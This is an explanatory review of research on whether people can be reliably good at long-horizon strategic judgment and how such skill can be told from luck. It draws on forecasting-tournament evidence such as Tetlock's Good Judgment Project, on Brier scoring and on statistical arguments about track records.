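# Can anyone be reliably good at long-horizon strategic judgment, and can it be detected?

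## What would count as good long-horizon strategic judgment?

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose goals and courses of action under uncertainty when the result depends partly on how other people respond. A government uses it when deciding whether to join an alliance, and a company uses it when committing to a technology that rivals may copy or overtake. The horizon is long when the outcome that tests the choice comes about five years or more later. That threshold is a convention. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and noted that definitions of "long-range" tend to be elastic, so the number of years matters more than the label.

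Scholars disagree about whether anyone can assess this ability. *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (Betts, 2000) examines ten critiques of the idea that military plans can serve political ends. It concludes that the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy are weak at best, but describes circumstances in which strategy can work. *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2024) replies that researchers can objectively measure one component of a leader's competence, foresight, but that most of the rest depends on values over which reasonable people differ. The same problem arises with AI. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compares language models with managers on "strategic foresight", defined as forming accurate judgments about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they unfold. That definition covers forecasting, which is only part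 of strategic judgment.

Skill means a stable difference between people (or AI systems) in expected results, as opposed to a difference that luck produced. "Expected" here means averaged over all the ways events might have gone. Asking whether anyone is reliably good at long-horizon strategy, and whether anyone else could tell, therefore involves four claims:

- The skill exists: some people's strategic choices have better expected results than other people's.
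- It is stable over time: those who choose better in one decade still do so in the next, after the technology, the rivals and their own position have changed.
- It carries over between domains, so that a general who reads wars well would also do well at running a company.
- Somebody can detect it early enough to act on the knowledge.

A skill can have some of these properties without the others. It could be real but fade as soon as the world changed, or last a lifetime but apply to only one field. Even a lasting, general skill could be of no help to a board that is hiring, because the evidence comes too late. A strategist who makes a fifteen-year judgment at 45 learns the result at 60.

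### Forecasting and choosing

Good strategy draws on at least three abilities: estimating what will happen, estimating what would happen under each available action, and choosing well among the actions. They are easy to confuse because the same person often does all three in one meeting.

Suppose a government is considering a defence treaty, and an adviser puts the chance of war within ten years at 20%. She thinks the government has an 80% chance of signing, and that the chance of war is 10% if it signs and 60% if it refuses (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%). A colleague also says 20%, but he believes the treaty won't affect the chance of war. Their forecasts will earn the same score, but only she has an urgent reason to recommend signing.

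Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, try to capture this difference by asking what would follow if a government put a policy into force immediately. Ordinary conditional questions, they point out, mix the effect of a policy with the politics of adopting it. A steep carbon tax might work and still look useless in the forecasts, because forecasters expect governments to adopt it only when Florida is under water. But a government either adopts a policy or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Karger and his co-authors concede that such counterfactual claims can never be objectively resolved.

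Past cases are limited evidence of what an action would cause. States that fear an attack are most likely to seek treaties, so signatories could fight more wars than other states even if every treaty made war less likely. Statisticians distinguish p(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x is present, from p(y|do(x)), the probability of y if someone intervenes to bring x about. *Everything Is Prediction* makes the general point that neither can be derived from the other, however accurate the predictions, without assumptions about causes that come from outside the predictive model.

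Choosing also requires values. Friedman and Zeckhauser set out the simplest case, in which an action succeeds with probability *p* or fails. Its expected utility is *p* × U(success) + (1 − *p*) × U(failure), where U is how good or bad each result would be. On the first adviser's numbers, the treaty cuts the chance of war by 50 percentage points, so signing is worthwhile if the treaty would do less than half as much harm as a war. A forecast cannot settle how to weigh a loss of independence against lives. A strategist also has to come up with the options, whereas a forecaster usually receives them.

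Some evidence suggests that good forecasters do not always make good choices. In the M6 competition, teams predicted the relative performance of financial assets and also built portfolios from them. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports no connection, across all submissions, between the accuracy of a team's forecasts and its investment results, and the best forecasters built rather inefficient portfolios on average. But most teams probably worked on the two tasks separately, so the result is weak evidence about how much accurate forecasts help an investor who uses them.

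### Good decisions that end badly

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two lotteries. Lottery A has a 60% chance of paying $10, and Lottery B has a 20% chance of paying $100. Otherwise, each pays nothing. On average A pays $6 and B pays $20, so anyone who is not highly averse to risk should take B.

Suppose one person chooses A and another chooses B, with independent draws. B, the better choice, pays 20% of the time, and the person who chose it then wins more. But 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) A pays and B does not, so the person who made the worse choice wins more. In the remaining 32% of cases both get nothing. An observer who ranked the two by the results of a single round would be wrong more than twice as often as right. An observer who counted successes over many rounds would also rank them wrongly, since A succeeds three times as often. Only total winnings over many rounds would reveal the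 better choice, and they can be compared because both lotteries pay in dollars.

People judge a decision by its result even when they have all the information they need to judge the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve pain and lengthen life, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The physician had the same information in both versions. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

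Outcomes are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey note that when an observer does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable but fallible hint that something was wrong with the decision. Outsiders usually don't know what heads of state and chief executives knew, and they rely on results partly because they have little other evidence.

### How to score a forecast

Estimating what will happen is the easiest of the three abilities to measure, provided the forecaster commits to a number and a date. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "this might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9. A forecaster whose prediction looks wrong can also always say that the event nearly happened or will still happen.

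The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 90% and says so can expect an average of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81), while the same person claiming certainty can expect 0.10.

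A good score can come from calibration or discrimination. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't; some papers measure it as "resolution" or "refinement". A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating by relying on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen.

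Tetlock and Karvetski's long-range data show how far that can go. Their 25-year questions about which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers came to 42, and for 5 of them the answer was yes, a base rate of 12%. Compare three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecast on the 42 questions | Brier score | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.119 | No insight at all |
| 12% for every country | 0.105 | Perfect calibration, no discrimination |
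| 50% for ten countries that include all five that changed, 0% for the rest | 0.060 | Perfect calibration, real discrimination |

Someone who always predicts no change gets less than half the score of someone who always guesses 50%, and could pass for an expert, so every score should be compared with a simple baseline. The 12% baseline is harsh because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that figure, and beating it takes more than routine knowledge.

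Some questions are also harder to forecast than others. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a meteorologist who forecasts rain in the Atacama Desert, one of the driest places on earth, with one who works on the summit of Mount Washington, where the weather is changeable. The Atacama forecaster will almost always have the better Brier score, whatever her ability. Weather records can be used to correct for this difference in difficulty. Major foreign policy decisions have no such records, so Friedman and Zeckhauser propose measuring "relative foresight" by comparing leaders with colleagues who judged the same matter on similar information.

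Their two main cases both concern Barack Obama. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the estimates Obama heard of the chance that bin Laden was there averaged 69%. Obama called it fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's Brier score on that question was 0.25, worse than the roughly 0.10 for the average estimate. But he ordered the raid, and it succeeded. By most accounts, Obama doubted the 2009 troop surge in Afghanistan more than his generals did, but he approved it, and it failed. One case of each kind is almost no evidence about Obama's ability, and the evidence on Afghanistan comes from memoirs and reporting rather than stated probabilities. But the two cases do show that more accurate forecasts and better outcomes don't always go together.

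### Why strategy is not a forecasting tournament

Starting in 2011, the US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament. Each year, a research team called the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of participants "superforecasters". They estimated probabilities for questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The tournament's questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*.

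Their record is the best evidence there is that some people judge the future better than others, but it doesn't prove that they are good strategists. A tournament has more than 200 questions, so good and bad luck can partly cancel out, whereas a president may decide on a major war only once or twice. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the comparison with poker, where a few hands reveal little about a player's skill but a long run of winnings reveals a good deal. Foreign policy offers few comparable decisions, and the circumstances differ each time.

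Strategists also face opponents who adapt. An army that expects an attack from the north and masses its troops there gives the enemy a reason to attack from the south, whereas oil prices don't move in order to prove a particular forecaster wrong. A strategist therefore also has to consider how the opponent will interpret their actions. Richard Nixon believed that seeming irrational could help him coerce adversaries, which makes sense only if those adversaries were trying to predict what he would do.

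Some judgments change the outcome they concern, so the accuracy of the forecast doesn't measure the quality of the choice. If a minister foresees a famine and imports enough grain to prevent it, her prediction turns out false even though she acted well. Karger and his co-authors have this in mind when they say that it would be poor form to celebrate anticipating a train wreck that someone could have averted. A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it describes. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a statistical model marks as hopeless, those patients die and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns of this in medicine. Similarly, a government that arms against a rival it judges to be hostile may provoke the hostility it predicted.

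The last difference, and the hardest to repair, is that people dispute what success means in strategy, often long after the event, whereas tournament organisers can write down in advance what will count as a yes. *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy* (Baldwin, 2000) lists what an assessor would have to settle: which goals the policy had, how fully it achieved them, with what losses and expense, and compared with what alternative. In the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, but it also wanted to restore Kuwait's government, keep Israel out of the fighting, reassure potential allies and deter imitators. A foreign ministry has no common unit for adding up such results, as a company does with money.

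A success rate doesn't solve this problem either. Baldwin cites an estimate that economic sanctions work 35% of the time and asks whether that is low. A batting average of 0.350 is excellent in baseball, but nobody knows what rate a competent government should achieve with sanctions. A leader can also raise the rate by attempting less, which Baldwin regards as redefining success rather than achieving it.

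A long horizon adds disagreement about when to judge the outcome. Napoleon won a string of battles against stronger opponents but ended in defeat and exile, so someone assessing his strategy in 1807 would have reached a very different verdict from someone assessing it in 1815.

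## Why is the skill hard to learn and hard to tell from luck?

The long wait for results makes strategic judgment hard to learn as well as hard to assess, because people improve at most tasks by finding out how their earlier attempts went.

The best-known account of when experience produces good judgment comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it, often successfully. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was confident he could predict who would do well, and he stayed confident after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

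In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the environment must have "high validity", meaning that cues a person could notice are stably related to what happens next or to the results of possible actions. Second, the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. For example, there are signs before a burning building collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions, because skilled and mistaken intuitions feel the same. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions they can specify.

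Long-horizon strategy only partly meets the first condition, high validity. An environment can be uncertain and still have high validity, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but good bets reliably improve the odds. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category as poker. But they describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, in which outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and most grand strategies depend on both warfare and political forecasting. A general can use regularities about supply lines and surprise, but the government that chose the war is also betting on what its allies will want in fifteen years.

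"Zero" is probably too strong. Kahneman and Klein rely on Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They also argue that the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But equal performance by experts and newspaper readers shows only that expertise adds nothing, and both groups could still be better than chance. Some things are also predictable over decades. Expecting no change would have worked well on the questions about new nuclear powers described above.

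The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a strategist makes one important ten-year judgment every year from the age of 30. She sees the first result at 40 and has seen about 20 by the time she is 60. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, and they learn the result of most games the same day.

People who make long-term judgments may get plenty of feedback on other parts of their job, which can make them overconfident. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when someone is skilled at some tasks in a profession but not others, and they think most expertise is like this. An intelligence analyst may often be right about what a foreign government will do next month and feel just as sure of her forecasts for the next decade, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

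### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous in the early twentieth century for diagnosing typhoid early. He predicted typhoid after feeling patients' tongues, and was invariably right because his hands were spreading the disease.

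Hogarth and his co-authors ask whether the setting in which people learn something matches the one in which they will use it. Their main example is a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. The manager never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, and may not notice if the pool of applicants gets worse. If all new hires get an excellent mentor, they may do well even if the test is useless.

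Governments have the same difficulties. They see the results of the policies they adopted but not of those they rejected, and the world changes between decisions. They also put money and prestige behind the policies they choose, which may make even a poor choice look good. Bad results can mislead too. In what psychologists call the "hot stove" effect, people avoid whatever burned them, so they never find out whether they were just unlucky. A country that loses one war of intervention may avoid all others for a generation and learn nothing more about when they work.

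More experience doesn't necessarily help. Random noise averages out as cases accumulate, but Hogarth and colleagues point out that a larger sample may be no use if the mismatch between past cases and current ones is systematic. For example, a diplomat may have forty years' experience of a world with two superpowers, but that world no longer exists.

Strategists may rely on analysis rather than intuition, as when a cabinet spends months on a treaty, and careful analysis can find regularities that are too weak for intuition to pick up. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical rules beat human judges in 63 and lost in only 8. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency. But building such a rule requires a body of similar cases, a measurable result and conditions that are unlikely to change. A bank has all of these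 for personal loans, but no foreign ministry has records of several hundred comparable decisions about how to deal with a rising power.

Simulation is a more promising substitute. Fire commanders learned partly from "virtual" experience, and Hogarth and Soyer found that people who experienced simulated results judged probabilities quite accurately. A war game can simulate ten years in a weekend. But the players learn the designers' assumptions about how rivals behave, which may be wrong.

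### How much a track record reveals

Even if some people acquire the skill, observers have to distinguish it from luck. We can model a person's score on one judgment as true skill plus luck. S is the variance of skill across people, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, and E is the variance of luck in one judgment. If luck is unrelated to skill, scores on a single judgment have variance S + E.

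Now average each person's scores over n judgments. Skill is the same every time, so it still contributes S. Luck partly cancels out, and if the judgments are independent, the variance of the average luck is E/n. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill:

reliability = S / (S + E/n)

Suppose E is nine times S. Reliability is then 0.1 for one judgment, 0.5 for nine and 0.9 for 81. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of how far someone's true skill is from average is their score's distance from average multiplied by the reliability. For someone who scores 10 points above average, that estimate is one point above average after one judgment, five after nine and nine after 81.

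For yes-or-no calls, a ratio of nine to one is optimistic. Take calls on which the average strategist is right half the time. Each call counts as 1 or 0, so its total variance is 0.25, and a nine-to-one ratio makes S equal to 0.025. That is a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which would mean that about a third of strategists have true hit rates below 34% or above 66%. If they differ less than that, an observer needs far more calls:

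| Standard deviation of true hit rates | E divided by S | Calls for reliability of 0.5 | Calls for reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 points | 24 | 24 | 216 |
| 5 points | 99 | 99 | 891 |

Differences in skill may well be small among people at the top. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a model from 1977 in which competition for promotion leaves only highly skilled managers, so luck accounts for most of the remaining differences in their results. In the formula, selection has reduced S. If a general staff consisted entirely of excellent strategists, it would be hard to tell from their records which of them was best.

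The formula also assumes that skill stays constant while the evidence comes in. That is reasonable if someone makes the 81 judgments within a year, but if they are spread over four decades, the result would average the person's skill from age 30 to 70.

Testing whether one strategist has skill can take about 150 independent calls. Suppose the strategist is right 60% of the time on calls that someone without skill would get right 50% of the time. By a common convention, a test should pass no more than 5% of people without skill and at least 80% of people with it. With 150 calls, a pass mark of 85 correct roughly meets both standards. Someone without skill would average 75 correct, with a standard deviation of about 6, and would pass about 5% of the time. The skilled strategist would average 90 and pass about 80% of the time.

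The strategist who has seen 20 results by the age of 60 falls far short of that. She would need at least 15 correct calls to keep the risk of a false pass below 5%. If her true hit rate is 60%, she has about a 13% chance of getting that many.

### Many judgments, one worldview

Judgments are rarely independent. Someone who believes that trade makes war unprofitable will be optimistic about dozens of questions at once, and if he is wrong about trade he will be wrong about many of them together. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two of his judgments. The variance of his average luck is then (E/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r) instead of E/n. His n judgments carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

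n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifty judgments with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent ones. With E nine times S, the reliability of his record falls from 0.85 to 0.34. Collecting more judgments of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can never exceed 1/r, which is five here. An observer would learn more from a few judgments on unrelated matters, or from a period when events favoured a different worldview.

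A long record can therefore be much weaker evidence of skill than it looks. An investor who was optimistic about one country throughout a thirty-year boom may have made hundreds of profitable decisions, but those decisions may amount to one correct judgment about the boom.

### Starting from the winners

In practice, people often notice a success and then ask who was responsible for it, rather than choosing a strategist first and then counting the results. If 1,000 strategists with no skill each make eight even-odds calls, about four of them will get all eight right, because the chance of doing so is 1 in 256.

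A perfect record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 have a true hit rate of 60% and the other 900 are guessing. On average, about 1.7 of the skilled strategists and 3.5 of the guessers will get all eight right. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a strategist is skilled from one in ten to about one in three, which means luck is still the more likely explanation.

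Survivorship bias makes the problem worse. Bankrupt founders and defeated ministers attract fewer admiring biographies, so readers can't see how many people failed after doing the same things as those who succeeded. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still misled them.

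Great success is sometimes a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a few signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they have more chances to be right about one.

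About 50 economists answered the survey every six months, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), and the researchers used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, then measured how often each economist had made an equally unusual forecast when an extreme outcome occurred. Economists who did well on this measure tended to have larger errors overall (a correlation of 0.53). The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

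Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited an intuition he formed while visiting a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous forecasting rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objects that three years of data is very little. This is a good objection, because fifty economists forecasting the same economy over three years share the same few surprises, so the study contains much less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The blog also objects that the correlation is partly built in, since anyone who often makes extreme forecasts will often be far from the truth. This is also correct, but a forecaster's admirers overlook it when they count the extreme forecasts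 that came true and ignore the ones that didn't.

But Denrell and Fang's survey data measure errors, while a strategist cares about payoffs. A bet that usually fails can still be the better choice, like the riskier of the two lotteries above. The study gives good reason not to treat one bold success as proof of foresight, but it doesn't show that bold people make worse choices.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how strong the effect can be. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of about 1. An imaginary "ideal" forecaster always gave the best possible estimate, while an "extremist" exaggerated hugely by adding 2.5 to that estimate every time. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against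 2.12. Those outcomes were so high partly because of luck, which even an ideal forecaster can't foresee.

The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends. To assess someone who warned of a financial crisis, an investigator should collect all their similar warnings and count how many were followed by a crisis. The mistake persists even where data are plentiful. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises comparisons that score weather models only when an extreme event occurs, because they don't penalise false alarms.

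Success can also make later success more likely. A company that was lucky one year starts the next with more money and better recruits, so a second success isn't independent of the first. *A normative theory of luck* cites a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which this effect is so strong that the most successful people are, on average, less skilled than the next most successful.

### What would make skill easier to detect

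Large differences in skill would help most in telling it from luck. A strategist who is right on 70% of even-odds calls needs only about 37 calls to pass the test, compared with 150 for one who is right on 60%. Extremely good or bad strategists might therefore be identifiable within a career, even if nobody could rank the people in between.

Graded outcomes also make skill easier to detect, because a yes-or-no result discards information about how well a decision turned out. Suppose the differences between a manager's results and a rival's follow a bell curve, and she beats the rival 60% of the time. An observer needs about 150 results to detect her skill by counting wins, but about 96 by using the size of each win or loss. This advantage can disappear where a few enormous successes dominate the total, as among start-ups, because one lucky result can outweigh all the others.

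A big decision also contains many smaller judgments. A government that goes to war has to judge whether its allies will join, how long the enemy can fight and what the occupation will cost. Ten such decisions with 15 judgments each would produce 150 judgments. But if errors within each decision correlate at 0.2, each set of 15 is equivalent to only about four independent judgments, and all 150 to about 39. That number is just enough to detect a hit rate of 70% but far too small to detect one of 60%. Some of the smaller judgments may also prove right or wrong early, which could shorten the wait for evidence.

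Showing that the skill exists is much easier than finding out who has it. Suppose that 1,000 strategists each make two independent judgments, with E again nine times S. People who do well on the first will tend to do slightly better than average on the second, with an expected correlation of 0.1 between the two scores. In a group that large, chance alone would seldom produce a correlation above 0.06, so researchers could be fairly confident that real differences exist. Studies of executives and heads of government use similar reasoning. But each person's two-judgment record would have a reliability of only 0.18, which is little help to a board choosing between two candidates.

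## Is anyone reliably good at short-range forecasting?

Forecasting tournaments provide many judgments, clear results and a common score, all of which long-horizon strategy lacks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began working on them in the mid-1980s. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives expected Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet Union so radically, yet both could explain it afterwards. He wanted a record of what experts believed before they knew the outcome.

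Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers 284 experts who gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, typically about events one to five years ahead. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. A question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert would divide ten points among the three outcomes. Collins summarises the method and results in a piece of the same title.

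On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They were no more accurate when they had more experience or when the question was in their own field. When experts were 85% confident, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time. On some kinds of question they struggled to beat simple rules that projected recent trends, and the better statistical models beat even the best experts.

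Tetlock claims that experts know less than they think on some kinds of question, and that on others they have a hard time beating simple benchmarks, including a chimpanzee throwing darts. Many people remember his book as showing that experts are no better than the chimpanzee, but he calls it a misconception that he thinks experts are useless. An average also hides differences between people. If half the experts did better than chance and half did worse, the group's average could match chance even though some members had real skill.

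Tetlock did find one such difference, in how the experts thought. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the odds that experts had stated in advance to calculate how much they should have revised their estimates after an unexpected result under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Foxes revised theirs by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

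The fox-hedgehog distinction has been less useful for picking out good forecasters. In a later tournament, Mellers, Stone and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a scale from fox to hedgehog, and the answers had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.09; *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015). However, one question is a crude measure of thinking style, and hedgehogs may not recognize themselves as such.

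### The Good Judgment Project

The US intelligence community sponsored that later tournament from 2011 to 2015. It attracted more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the tournament's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. They were mostly American men, with an average age of 36, and scored well above the general population on intelligence and political knowledge. Any differences in skill were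 therefore among able, interested people.

Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and the researchers averaged each person's daily Brier scores. The published scores run from 0 to 2, so the figures below are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used above. Because people chose which questions to answer, the main analyses compared each forecaster with others who had answered the same question, so that nobody gained an advantage by picking easy ones.

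Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average score was 0.15, compared with 0.265 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. That is a weak baseline, but the differences between forecasters don't depend on it. Those differences were highly consistent, and the estimated reliability of the scores (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.88.

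People answered an average of 121 questions. By the formula above, a reliability of 0.88 over that many questions implies that the variance of luck on one question was about 16 times the variance of skill. A single question would have a reliability of only about 0.06, and a forecaster would need to answer about 150 to reach 0.9. This calculation is rough, but it shows that skill was detectable in the tournament mainly because people answered so many questions.

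Differences in skill also appeared early. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered about 15 questions. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. People who did well on questions about one region of the world, or questions of one duration, also tended to do well on the others.

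### Did the superforecasters stay on top?

After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that Tetlock simply took the top 60 of about 2,800 volunteers and called them superforecasters. Because they were chosen for their first-year results, only their later results count as evidence of skill.

If luck had put them there, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Even with real skill they should have fallen back a little: on the rough figures above, a forecaster who answered 48 questions, the first-year average, should have kept about three-quarters of their lead. Instead, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign that the group fell back at all. These are average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

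| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained ordinary teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week of a question, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals in the last week, when much more was known.

Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. By chance alone, about 2% would have.

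But the superforecasters also gained an advantage in the second year by working with each other. The researchers did not randomly assign half of the top 60 to work alone, so nobody can say how much of the lead came from the people and how much from the teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) describes them as "partly discovered and partly created". The comparison of the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters is cleaner evidence of lasting skill, because it leaves out the elite teams.

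### What made forecasters better

The project could test some causes directly, because it assigned people at random to receive training or not, and to work in teams or alone. Other factors were only associated with accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report these correlations, with signs reversed here so that a higher number means a stronger link with accuracy:

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Random assignment? |
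|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | No |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | Yes |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | No |
| Intelligence (combined tests) | 0.22 | No |
| Political knowledge (combined tests) | 0.22 | No |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | Yes |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 | No |

The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. Teams of 10 to 15 people also did better than individuals in all four years, according to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Team members shared news articles and argued over each other's reasons.

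In a statistical model of the forecasts, more than half of the improvement from training, from teams and from putting the best forecasters together in elite teams came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Forecasters can apparently improve a good deal just by being more consistent. The researchers had expected training to work mainly by removing biases, and elite teams to help partly by finding better information.

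Tests taken before the tournament were of limited use for finding the best forecasters. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. Adding training, teamwork and working habits raised the correlation to 0.64, or about 41% of the variation. Intelligence also mattered less over time. Scores on one pattern-recognition test had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only 0.10 on the last 50.

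### How good are working professionals?

Most of the project's forecasters were volunteers with no responsibility for the results. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

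The analysts did very well. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always stating the base rate would have scored 0.240. About 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study. The analysts were also underconfident, since events they rated as highly probable happened even more often than they predicted.

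Experience helped, unlike in Tetlock's study. For a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. But managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often contributed, so these results are weak evidence about individuals and may better reflect how the office worked.

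Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of those with numbers attached, and others too vague to have a number. Forecasters often avoid being wrong by being vague, so these exclusions could have made the analysts look better than they were. The score was still good when the researchers included these forecasts. It worsened to 0.090 when they put the unclear outcomes back in, and to 0.097 when they treated the vague forecasts as fifty-fifty.

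Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, raise a more serious problem, which is that the two sets of experts answered different questions, and nobody knows how much harder one group's questions were. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests many of the questions were easy. 96% of them looked less than a year ahead, whereas Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-term forecasts, often of five years or more. Over similar periods, the Good Judgment Project's best teams scored about as well as the Canadians.

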